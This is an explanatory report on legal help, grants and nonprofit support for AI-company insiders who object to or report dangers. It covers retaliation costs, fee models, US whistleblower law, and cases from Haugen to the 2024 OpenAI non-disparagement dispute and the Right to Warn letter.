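# Outside legal and financial support for AI insiders who object or report

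## What insiders stand to lose and how legal help is paid for

Outside lawyers, nonprofit groups and donors help insiders who object to what an AI company is doing or report it. Insiders are current or former employees or contractors who know things about a company or its systems that the public does not. The support is mainly free legal help and grants for legal costs, though some groups also pay for counselling, personal security or living expenses. Much of it concerns the United States, where most of the largest AI companies have their headquarters and where the law protects workers who report fraud far better than those who report dangers.

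Three acts can leave an insider needing outside legal or financial support. Objecting inside the company means telling a manager, a safety team or the board that a decision is wrong. Disclosure means passing information about a danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, a lawmaker, a journalist or the public. In a safety halt, an employee decides to stop, or refuses to continue, training or deploying an AI system because of a danger. Employers can respond to any of these acts with retaliation, meaning punishment such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.

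Evidence from fraud cases suggests that insiders who object internally risk retaliation, even though this looks like the safest option. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court papers from employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Of these employees, 897 had first raised the matter inside the firm. They reported that the firm ignored the complaint in 60% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. Firms fired 37% of them, harassed 16% and demoted 6%, while about a fifth met no retaliation. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and employees whose companies quietly fixed the problem had no reason to sue, so internal objectors in general probably fare better.

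An insider's legal protection depends on what she reports and to whom. The False Claims Act forbids employers to discharge, suspend or demote someone for reporting fraud against the government (*Whistleblower Protections*, 2026). No comparable federal law protects someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of that gap, but Senator Chuck Grassley tried and failed to pass it quickly through the Senate in late September 2026. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the bill covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, if they are made to appropriate government officials or to someone inside the company. It does not cover reports to newspapers. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, California's whistleblower statute covered only reports of lawbreaking.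 The state has since enacted SB 53, which protects some employees who disclose critical risks from the most advanced models.

These laws mostly protect people who give information, so they don't fit safety halts well. An engineer who declines to start a training run hasn't informed anyone until she explains her reasons to someone the statute recognises.

### How large the losses are

An insider who faces retaliation may have to pay lawyers and may lose salary during and after the dispute, company shares, and later jobs. Her health and personal safety can suffer too. In *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people at AI companies, puts legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000 and lost income at 7 to 10% a year. Both figures come from outside the AI industry, and one is much better supported than the other.

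For legal fees, AIWI cites an article for federal employees, Fedweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*. The only sum the article gives is the $20,000 that one person had spent on lawyers; that person had also lost a home. Fedweek was summarising *Whistleblowers* (2025), a report on retaliation at the Department of Veterans Affairs by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Twenty-one employees who had settled retaliation claims completed GAO's survey, and GAO warns against generalising from their answers. One reported $40,000 in legal fees. Another wrote that litigation had cost three times the damages.

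The bottom of AIWI's range rests on one remark, and nothing in the article it cites supports the top. The top figure, $200,000, is a guess, but a reasonable one. The Veterans Affairs employees all settled, and they could take their complaints to public offices that investigate retaliation. An engineer who sues a private company all the way to trial may well spend more than they did.

The income figure has a proper study behind it. It comes from Dey and colleagues, whose own summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, AIWI also uses for its estimate of awards. They matched 86 whistleblowers with 86 people of similar age and position at the same firms and compared the two groups one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. The whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. (AIWI's "10%" is generous rounding.)

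Dey and colleagues' measure of lost income is weak because they could not see anyone's pay and instead used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who loses half her salary but stays in the same house shows no loss. They also found 89 career histories on a professional networking site, with an average gap of 1.1 years before the next job. At the average income they report before the lawsuit, $75,592 a year, the gap alone comes to about $83,000 in lost pay, or nearly thirteen years of the $6,500 annual loss. AIWI holds that legal fees tend to be the largest share of the cost, but on these figures lost pay is often larger.

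Whistleblowers who sought help report worse losses. Kenny and Fotaki's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* presents a 2018 survey of 92 whistleblowers, all of whom had left their role because they spoke out. The average total cost was £216,987, and £483,654 among those whose income had fallen. Two-thirds of those who gave details earned less than before, and 40% of respondents had spent over 1,000 hours on their disclosure. Kenny and Fotaki recruited through advocacy groups and personal contacts, and they suggest that this understates the cost, since such people have better support than most. It could as easily overstate the cost, because someone who found a good job within a month has less reason to be in touch with an advocacy group.

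In older survey results quoted by the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for employees, 69% of whistleblowers reported losing their job or being forced to retire, and 64% reported being blacklisted. But 52% of the people whose careers Dey and colleagues traced found a next job at least as good as the old one. Both findings can be true, because a person can lose one job and find another, but quoting only one of them gives a selective picture.

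Whistleblowers who receive large awards can still suffer serious personal harm. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 26 people who had reported drug companies. Bankhead (2010) reports that thirteen had stress-related health problems, six had divorced or had severe marital trouble, and at least eight had suffered "devastating" financial consequences such as foreclosure. Their median award was $3 million. They generally felt that the money had not been worth what they went through, yet 22 of the 26 still believed they had been right to act.

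None of these studies measured lost equity, the loss that weighs most on many AI insiders. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. An employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares, and a company's exit terms can endanger even the vested ones. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. That is about three hundred times the yearly income loss that Dey and colleagues measured, so the 7 to 10% is close to irrelevant for a senior AI researcher.

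### Ways of paying a lawyer

Clients usually pay by the hour, win or lose, and so carry the whole risk. At an illustrative $400 an hour, AIWI's range would pay for 50 to 500 hours of work. Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* advises clients to compare bills with estimates, to require their written consent before a bill exceeds a set maximum, and to offer to do minor tasks themselves. Some lawyers instead charge a flat fee, which makes the cost certain and suits a bounded job, such as reviewing an exit agreement. Flat fees work poorly for long lawsuits, because nobody can predict the hours and the lawyer gains nothing from extra effort.

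A pro bono lawyer charges the client nothing. The cost falls on a law firm, which gives up hours it could have billed, or on a nonprofit, which pays staff lawyers out of donations. These lawyers do not need the case to produce money, but their time is limited and they choose whom to help.

With a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the money if the case succeeds and earns nothing if it fails. For some employees this is the only affordable way to sue. The Handbook notes that the lawyer has little financial incentive to keep working hard once the easy settlement talks have failed, which clients may not expect. The arrangement also doesn't cover every cost. *Litigate-for-impact*, an online appeal to fund a lawsuit against an AI company, sought money for expenses such as filing fees and the law firm's travel, which the plaintiff owed whatever the outcome, even though the lawyer would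 work on contingency.

Fee-shifting rules make a losing employer pay the winning employee's lawyer. The False Claims Act has such a rule, so a lawyer can earn a fair fee even when the recovery is modest. These rules help only employees who win claims under statutes that include them.

The last source of payment is a whistleblower award, a share of a government penalty or recovery that goes to the person whose report led to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects. Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower gets 15 to 25% if the Department of Justice joins the suit and 25 to 30% if she wins without it. AIWI's page mistakenly describes 15 to 30% as the attorney's fee. That share goes to the whistleblower, and the lawyer takes an agreed part of it.

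These arrangements can also be combined. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, charges its clients no fees but takes a small share of any SEC award, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*.

### A fraud and a lawful danger, in numbers

Suppose an engineer learns that her company sold an AI system to a federal agency and faked the test results the contract required. Her lawyer files a False Claims Act suit under seal, so at first only the government knows about it. The Department of Justice investigates, usually for about two years, and decides whether to join. The law triples the government's damages, so a loss of a little over $3 million can lead to a $10 million recovery.

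If the government joins the case, the engineer's award is between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. At 20%, the average share in the sample that Dey and colleagues studied, it is $2 million. If her contract gives the lawyer a third (an assumption, since terms vary), the lawyer earns about $667,000 and she keeps about $1.33 million before expenses and tax.

The lawyer, however, has to decide at the start whether to take the case. Suppose it will need 500 hours, worth $200,000 at $400 an hour. Ignoring fee-shifting, the lawyer breaks even if the chance of success is about 30%. Dey and colleagues put the share of suits that settle at 18.5%, and the average wait for the money at four years. A careful lawyer would therefore refuse the average fraud case even at this size and accept the strong ones. AIWI says whistleblowers under the Act can expect about $140,000, but that is an average, and most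 people who file receive nothing. Dey and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the 18.5% by an average settlement of $3.8 million and an average share of 20%.

Finding a lawyer for a small case is even harder. Kwok (2011), in *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False Claims Act*, found that a tax code change that raised the real value of awards led to more cases worth under $440,000. Presumably, some of these cases had not been worth bringing at the ordinary percentage.

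Suppose a colleague of the engineer tests a model during training and finds that it can plan cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company continues the training run, which no law forbids, and the colleague reports the danger in confidence to a government agency. This report may be worth far more to the public than the first one. In a similar hypothetical case, Bullock and Arnold describe attacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. But an award is a percentage of the money the government collects, and averting a disaster brings in no money, so the colleague would receive no award.

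| | Fraud report | Report of a lawful danger |
|---|---|---|
| Government recovery | $10 million | $0 |
| Award at 20% | $2 million | $0 |
| Lawyer's third | $667,000 | $0 |
| Insider's remainder | $1.33 million | $0 |
| Value of the lawyer's time | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of success at which the lawyer breaks even | 30% | none |

The colleague could still sue for retaliation if the company dismissed her, and a contingency lawyer might consider the case. Suppose she lost $600,000 in pay and shares. A third of that is $200,000, which equals the value of the lawyer's time, so the lawyer would have to be certain of winning to break even. With $2 million at stake, the required chance falls back to 30%. Highly paid people with a lot of equity may therefore find a lawyer, while a junior tester or a contractor probably will not.

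Two lawyers gave different views of an insider's chances of legal protection in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* (2024). Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, pointed out that about 45 states recognise a public policy exception, which lets some dismissed workers sue even though their employer could normally fire them at will. He thought a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, thought an employee would have little federal protection unless her report fell under an existing statute, such as the one on securities fraud. Both can be right, since Kohn spoke of state law and Rapp of federal law, but an insider would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether a judge agrees with Kohn. She would also have to prove her employer's motive, which Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody can do.

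The pending federal bill would raise those odds, so more private lawyers would be willing to take a dismissal case. The first column of the table would still be the only one with an award. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) confirms that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting. Free counsel and grants matter most to the second engineer because they pay for a lawyer's hours whether or not the case brings in any money.

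### Advice before the first complaint

An insider who has not yet complained has no damages for a contingency lawyer to take a share of, but this is when legal advice helps most. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *5 Rewards and Drawbacks of Being a Whistleblower*, a lawyer writes that clients often seek help because of retaliation, and that retaliation laws often require a fast response. By the time they are retaliated against, clients have already chosen their words, audience and evidence, and the lawyer has to work with those choices.

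Each of those choices can decide a case. A law like the pending federal bill would protect an insider who discloses facts in a letter to an agency, but not one who discloses the same facts in an interview. Order matters under the False Claims Act, which bars claims that mirror an earlier suit or repeat matters already disclosed publicly. An engineer who goes to the press before filing can therefore damage a claim worth $2 million. Talking about the case after filing can also damage it, because a court may dismiss a case for breach of the seal.

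How an employee words a concern also matters. Rapp argued that a company that lies to its investors about the risks of its AI may have committed securities fraud. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company misrepresents its safety tests in public statements. A lawyer who hears such a story early will ask who relied on those statements, and may find a reportable violation in conduct the insider thought was dangerous but legal. An employee who has written only "I think this model is unsafe" has left the misrepresentation out of the record.

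Advice at this stage is also cheap compared with litigation. Two or three one-hour consultations at $400 an hour cost $800 to $1,200. Nine of the 21 people who answered GAO's survey had waited between two and six years for a settlement, and nine respondents volunteered that people need an attorney to get through the process.

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from being demanded in court, and it normally covers a first consultation even if the lawyer never takes the case. AIWI adds that a lawyer can bring in a technical expert under the same protection, which is useful when the question is whether a model is dangerous. According to Outten & Golden, an American employment law firm, exceptions in law and public policy also allow an insider who is considering a whistleblower case to discuss her employer's confidential information with her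 own lawyer. The firm says these exceptions do not cover classified information or the employer's own privileged communications, such as a memo from the company's lawyers.

Legal privilege protects an insider's conversations with her lawyer but not the underlying facts. If she copied files, the other side can ask her under oath whether she did, even if she has told her lawyer. Conversations with friends or colleagues are not privileged, and conversations with support group staff who are not working with the group's lawyers may not be either.

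Chatbots are especially risky for AI workers preparing a legal case. Dave Joch, a partner at Outten & Golden, said in an interview with a whistleblower support group that a growing proportion of his clients use AI tools to write everything from case summaries to their first email to him (Outten & Golden, 2026). The firm warns that a chatbot has no duty to keep a user's information confidential, and courts have already forced some AI companies to retain and hand over what users typed. An employee who describes her case to a chatbot may also breach her confidentiality agreement.

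## Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and the support available before 2024

Before 2024, a technology employee who could not afford legal advice had to turn to nonprofits that served whistleblowers from every industry. One of the oldest is the Government Accountability Project, which represents people who report wrongdoing by governments or companies. Its legal director, Tom Devine, has worked there since 1979 and has helped over 7,000 whistleblowers, formally or informally, according to Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*. The group charges greatly reduced rates, and nothing while a client is out of work and without resources. Clients start paying when they find a new job, and the group asks those whose retaliation claims reach active litigation to pay litigation costs. It receives hundreds of requests a year and turns away some that fit its mission.

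The National Whistleblower Center, which Stephen Kohn helped to found in 1988, concentrates on finding people a lawyer. Its *Find A Whistleblower Attorney* describes a free referral programme that has connected hundreds of whistleblowers with private attorneys. A referral is little help to someone whose case will recover no money. The center is also small, with 2024 revenue of $440,000 and spending of $480,000, according to ProPublica's *National Whistleblower Center*.

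Insiders who handle classified work can also get free help from WHISPeR, which the human rights lawyer Jesselyn Radack founded in 2015 to defend national security whistleblowers. AIWI reports that her team now regards AI as the new frontier of whistleblowing.

### Whistleblower Aid's lawyers and their terms

Two newer groups, both founded in 2017, took on some of the best-known technology cases. Whistleblower Aid takes information to regulators and Congress, and The Signals Network supports people who take it to the press.

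Whistleblower Aid grew out of its founder's case. John Tye ran the US State Department's internet freedom section until 2014 and came to believe that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' communications without warrants. According to Whistleblower Aid, he paid two lawyers, one of them Mark Zaid, instead of contacting a reporter. He and Zaid then set up a nonprofit law firm to do the same work for others for free. It began with federal workers and contractors. Government Executive's *New Whistleblower Group Offers Legal Alternative to Leaking* (2017) describes a launch campaign that used advertisements on the Washington Metro, trucks with billboards circling government agencies, and thousands of whistles. About half of the firm's cases now come from the technology sector.

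Whistleblower Aid distinguishes whistleblowing, which means exposing lawbreaking, from leaking, which means giving classified or confidential material to someone with no legal right to it. A prospective client can contact the organization through *SecureDrop*, an anonymous messaging system, and stay unnamed while its lawyers decide whether they can help. If they accept the case, the lawyers prepare a disclosure and take it to the agencies and congressional committees that can lawfully receive it. For securities fraud, they can file confidentially with the SEC and seek an award, which the SEC pays only when its case brings in more than $1 million.

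Whistleblower Aid depends on donations, apart from its small share of any SEC award. It asks people not to donate if they might one day need its lawyers, presumably because a donation leaves a record of contact.

The group offers no money for rent or lost salary. AIWI lists the group's lawyers as licensed in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, but not in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. This hardly affects a report to a federal agency, but a dismissed engineer who wants to sue in a California court would also need a California lawyer.

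### Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had already been talking to a Wall Street Journal reporter when she approached Whistleblower Aid in 2021. She had copied thousands of pages of internal research, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook was not obviously breaking any law by running a product its own researchers thought harmful, so her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that the company had told investors things its research contradicted.

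According to AIWI, Whistleblower Aid also helped her release the documents, arranged congressional hearings and coordinated coverage with the Journal and the television programme 60 Minutes. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, and AIWI credits the case with informing later investigations and bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act. But in the three years after she filed her complaints, the SEC announced no penalty against the company over her allegations, so she had no award to collect.

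Peiter Zatko had an easier legal argument. He alleged that Twitter, which had fired him as head of security in January 2022, was violating a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that required it to protect users' data. Whistleblower Aid and its co-counsel, the employment law firm Katz Banks & Kumin, submitted his disclosures to the SEC, the Department of Justice, the FTC and congressional committees. He testified to the Senate in September 2022.

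The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Twitter had agreed in June, before Zatko filed his disclosures, to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. In return he accepted limits on speaking publicly about Twitter, with exceptions for congressional hearings and government whistleblower complaints. Whistleblower Aid uses those channels, so he could take the settlement and still make his disclosures. An insider paid less than a senior executive would have had much less to bargain with.

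### Funding that follows the headlines

Whistleblower Aid has spent about $2 million a year since 2020, but its income has not stayed near that level, according to its tax filings in ProPublica's database, which lists the group as *Values United*. The listing has no 2018 figures.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $0.02 million | $0.64 million | −$0.62 million |
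| 2019 | $1.41 million | $1.17 million | −$1.49 million |
| 2020 | $2.46 million | $2.02 million | −$1.05 million |
| 2021 | $2.19 million | $2.29 million | −$1.15 million |
| 2022 | $3.72 million | $2.05 million | $0.51 million |
| 2023 | $1.26 million | $1.89 million | −$0.12 million |
| 2024 | $1.36 million | $2.14 million | −$0.52 million |

Revenue peaked in the year after Haugen testified, which was also the year Zatko testified, and then fell by two-thirds. Donors probably respond to cases they have read about, as they certainly did in 2019, when the group raised money online for the legal costs of the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Donald Trump's first impeachment. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that thousands of small donors had given more than $180,000 against an initial goal of $100,000.

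Before the large donations came in, Whistleblower Aid's founder, Tye, covered part of the cost himself by working without pay. Stiffman reported in *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, Whistleblower Aid Sees Uptick in Informants* that he had done so since February 2017. At the time of the report, Tye and one other lawyer were the only full-time employees. The 2020 filing lists $627,980 in compensation to Tye but only $211,348 in executive pay expense for that year, so much of the money was probably back pay. By 2024 the staff had grown, and salaries made up about half of spending.

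The group ended 2024 owing about half a million dollars more than it owned. It had survived years of negative balances before that, but the risk matters to clients because disclosures can take years to produce a result. Awards are not covering the shortfall. Contributions made up 98% of its 2024 revenue, and all income from services totaled $28,014.

### Whistleblower Aid's recent technology cases

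Its most prominent technology case of 2025 concerned children's safety in Meta's virtual reality products. Six current and former researchers provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, alleging that Meta had suppressed research on harm to young users. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a Senate hearing, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). The Senate's copy of *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) has the bracketed note "add wba logo" at the top, so Whistleblower Aid evidently helped prepare it.

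A Meta spokesperson said the disclosure was stitched together to fit a false narrative. Sattizahn (2025) rejected this in his written answers to senators, noting that there were six witnesses and that they had worked on both hardware and software over nearly a decade. Eight days after the hearing, a bipartisan group of senators demanded Meta's internal research on users under 13 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025).

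Whistleblower Aid also represents Daniel Berulis, who reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, may have taken sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board. AIWI says he has since faced physical intimidation. His case concerns technology in government and the Meta case concerned virtual reality, so neither is about the danger of an AI model.

AIWI's profile of Whistleblower Aid, written for AI insiders, mentions past clients from companies such as Facebook, Twitter and Airbnb but names none from a company whose main business is AI. Whistleblower Aid's *Latest* page lists no cases and refers readers to the group's social media accounts. No technology case from 2026 appears in either place. The group may well have AI clients it has not publicised.

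An AI insider would also have to meet its test for taking cases. AIWI lists cases with "no clear law-breaking but with significant public interest" as acceptable, and cases with no suspected lawbreaking as out of scope. The two entries are consistent if a reasonable suspicion is enough. An engineer who thinks her company misled the FTC about its safety tests could then qualify before she can prove it, while one who reports a danger that everyone agrees is legal could not.

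### The Signals Network's care for journalists' sources

The Signals Network does not require whistleblowers to be reporting a broken law. It grew out of a problem in investigative reporting. Journalists can promise to keep a source's name secret, but they can't easily find the source a therapist or a safe place to stay without compromising the story. GIJN, an international association for investigative journalism, described the network's first model as an attempt to separate responsibility for a source's welfare from responsibility for what the source reveals. In the pilot, five media groups, including The Telegraph, Die Zeit and The Intercept, used the network's secure communications system to ask for tips about the misuse of big data.

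The Signals Network, a San Francisco nonprofit, now also helps people who have not yet decided whether to speak. Its *How we support whistleblowers* defines a whistleblower as someone who has disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, information from work about a threat or harm to the public interest. The network's lawyers advise on the risks of talking to the press and help people find outside counsel. Staff arrange counselling, bring in security specialists, manage interviews and help with the search for a next job. Halgand-Mishra (2025), in *GIJN 2025*, also lists temporary safe housing. AI insiders are eligible for the network's grants for legal, medical and other costs.

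The Signals Network represents a person only after giving written notice and signing a retainer agreement, so writing to it does not make someone a client. Clients who seek legal advice have attorney-client privilege, while everyone else has only the network's promise of confidentiality.

Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* includes Daniel Motaung among the people The Signals Network has supported. Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to review violent and disturbing Facebook posts for Sama, a Meta contractor. Sama dismissed him after he tried to organise his colleagues over pay and conditions, and TIME published his story in February 2022. The network's own profile on Idealist, *The Signals Network*, mentions protecting whistleblowers in Africa as part of TIME's report on content moderation in Kenya,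 but doesn't name him.

Kenyan lawyers, backed by the British legal nonprofit Foxglove, separately handled his lawsuit, which they filed against Meta and Sama in May 2022 over alleged forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. In September 2024, more than two years later, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in the country, but the allegations themselves had not been decided. A safe house and a few months of counselling can support a source through publication, but a lawsuit like this one lasts far longer.

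In the network's other cases, too, its support was separate from the whistleblower's representation in court or before Congress, though lists of "its" whistleblowers tend to obscure this. Its only public case of 2025 was that of Victoria Flores, a former commander in a California sheriff's office, who sued for retaliation with Paul Hoffman as her attorney. The network also supported Mark MacGann, the former lobbyist who gave The Guardian more than 124,000 internal Uber files, and Anika Collier Navaroli, who gave evidence about Twitter's role before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

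### How many people the network can help

The Signals Network received 151 requests for support in 2024 and supported 40 people (The Signals Network, 2025). In 2025 it received 556 requests and supported 79 people, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The share of requests that led to support therefore fell from about 26% to 14%. This does not prove that the network turned away more deserving cases, because some requests must have had nothing to do with whistleblowing. Demand is still rising. The network's *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026) reports 220 requests in the first three months of 2026, and its growth rates imply about 69 in the same period a year earlier.

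Whistleblowers cannot count on support from The Signals Network. According to its *How our organization supports whistleblowers*, a board committee decides whom to support at its own discretion, on the executive director's recommendation, after weighing the global, human, financial and public interest impact of the information. A contractor with a true but minor story would probably do badly under those criteria. Of the 79 people supported in 2025, 78 stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many worked at AI companies.

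The network budgeted for revenue of $856,000 and expenses of $738,000 in the year to June 2026. Staff and consultants account for $580,000 of the spending, and the whistleblower protection programme for $105,000. The programme's budget works out at about $1,330 for each of the 79 people supported in 2025, enough for a little over three hours with a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. The help is worth more than that, because the network's own lawyers and staff do much of the work. The protection fund came under such pressure in 2025 that the network appealed to its supporters for money. Its donors include the MacArthur and Knight foundations, The New York Times and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

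According to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, the fund can pay some living expenses but not long-term ones, which its budget would hardly allow. Replacing the pay that one average whistleblower in Dey and colleagues' sample lost between jobs would use most of the programme's money for the year, and an AI researcher's salary is several times higher.

The Signals Network could support an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, but it usually works through journalists, and the pending federal bill does not cover disclosures to them. Whistleblower Aid would take her to a regulator, which is safer, but only if its lawyers suspected a violation. The network's definition also requires some intention to disclose, so it excludes an engineer who stops work but has no plans to tell the public.

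The Signals Network played a small public part in the first major AI case. In July 2024, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's non-disclosure agreements. Jennifer Gibson, then the network's legal director and later a co-founder of the reporting service Psst, called the agreements illegal in the network's *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024). The network did not claim to represent the whistleblowers.

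## Free lawyers for former OpenAI employees in 2024

The agreements that Gibson called illegal were among the exit papers OpenAI gave to departing employees. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed their terms on 17 May 2024. She wrote that a non-disparagement agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that merely acknowledging the agreement would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

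Equity at OpenAI consisted of profit participation units, which entitle the holder to part of the company's profits. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

OpenAI's employment contract required anyone leaving to sign a general release or give up their vested units. In a general release, an employee normally gives up the right to sue over things that happened during the job, but the release OpenAI presented to departing employees also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. One separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's reporting, gave the employee 60 days to sign, and Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week. Because those who signed could not mention the ban, the next person to resign was unlikely to have heard of it.

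### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years working on governance, safety and forecasts of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces Kokotajlo's later statement explaining why he had not signed. He and his wife had decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

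On 11 May Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had $300,000 to $350,000 left. The forum user he was answering had talked of raising money to replace a substantial part of the loss, but Kokotajlo said the family was doing fine.

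His refusal did not free him completely, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still applied. He could now say that the company was reckless, but he could not safely give examples that depended on internal information.

### The call for attorneys

After the Vox report, a lawyer posted *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include many people worried about AI. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, but thought the ban was unenforceable and asked Californian lawyers to help anyone affected.

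The argument rested on a general principle of contract law that one side cannot impose new terms unless the other gets something new in return. An employer can usually change the terms for current staff because they get to keep their jobs. A departing employee gets no such benefit, and her vested units already belong to her, so OpenAI was asking for lifelong silence and offering nothing new in return.

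The author saw two ways this argument might fail. The employment contract might define "general release" broadly enough to include a ban on criticism. OpenAI might also have added a small benefit to the exit papers, such as a promise not to disparage the employee in return, which could be enough because the law requires an exchange but not an equal one. On this analysis, employees who had not signed could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak, while those who had signed might be bound by what they signed.

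One commenter guessed that a Californian employment lawyer's opinion would cost in the "low thousands" of dollars, and another invited anyone with a good plan to ask for funding. A third objected to lawyers working for free, arguing that former OpenAI employees had the resources to organise and hire their own lawyers, and that law firms that represent employees had probably contacted them already.

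The commenter replied that a strong public argument against the contracts would make former employees more willing to speak, so outsiders would learn more about OpenAI. Many people bound by such agreements never question them because they want a quiet life, and the commenter wanted to free them so that others could use what they knew.

The objection is correct about someone in Kokotajlo's position in April. A few thousand dollars is little to pay for advice on a $1.7 million decision, even for someone whose wealth is mostly in units that are hard to sell. The objection is much weaker for people who had already signed. They had kept their equity, so a lawyer's opinion that they were free to speak would have brought them no money, and if they acted on it and the lawyer was wrong, they could have lost everything. Regulators, the public and colleagues still at the company would have benefited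 from their speaking, but none of them was going to pay for the lawyer.

A free memo would still have been only one lawyer's view, and a former employee with most of her savings at stake might reasonably have waited for a judge's ruling.

### Lawrence Lessig's clients

The best-known lawyer to offer free help was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard Law School professor who had represented Frances Haugen. After the Vox story appeared, he approached Kokotajlo and offered to represent him pro bono. Kokotajlo accepted, and he recommended Lessig to others who contacted him and felt the same way.

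Lessig told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he was keen to help because he thought people who knew about the dangers of AI needed to be free to say which dangers companies were neglecting. He had ten clients when he wrote an opinion piece for CNN in early June 2024 and fifteen about a week later. According to AIWI, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, so fifteen clients would be about 3% of those affected.

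He said that he was examining "every legal option", including suing OpenAI if necessary and pressing for legislation, so that his clients could speak without fear of liability. He did not mention seeking damages, and by June there were few to seek, because OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. Before that promise, a one-third share of a $1.7 million recovery would have earned a contingency lawyer about $567,000. Afterward, there was no such recovery to share, though his clients still worried that the company might sue them.

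Lessig's legal argument differed from the one on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said California treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot take back when an employee leaves unless the employee agrees to further terms that allow it. Lessig thought Kokotajlo was free to talk because he had not agreed to any further terms.

Both arguments are strong for former employees who refused to sign and doubtful for those who signed, who were by far the larger group. A voluntary release by OpenAI was therefore most valuable to the signers, and it would also come faster than a lawsuit.

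### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to AIWI, the Associated Press described Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, as co-organisers. AIWI describes Lessig as the group's lawyer, while *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) mentions only some of the signers as his clients. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, so at least four of his fifteen clients did not sign.

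All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did too little to protect people worried about dangers that were still legal. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) contrasted this with Stephen Kohn's more hopeful view of state law.

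The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff criticise openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

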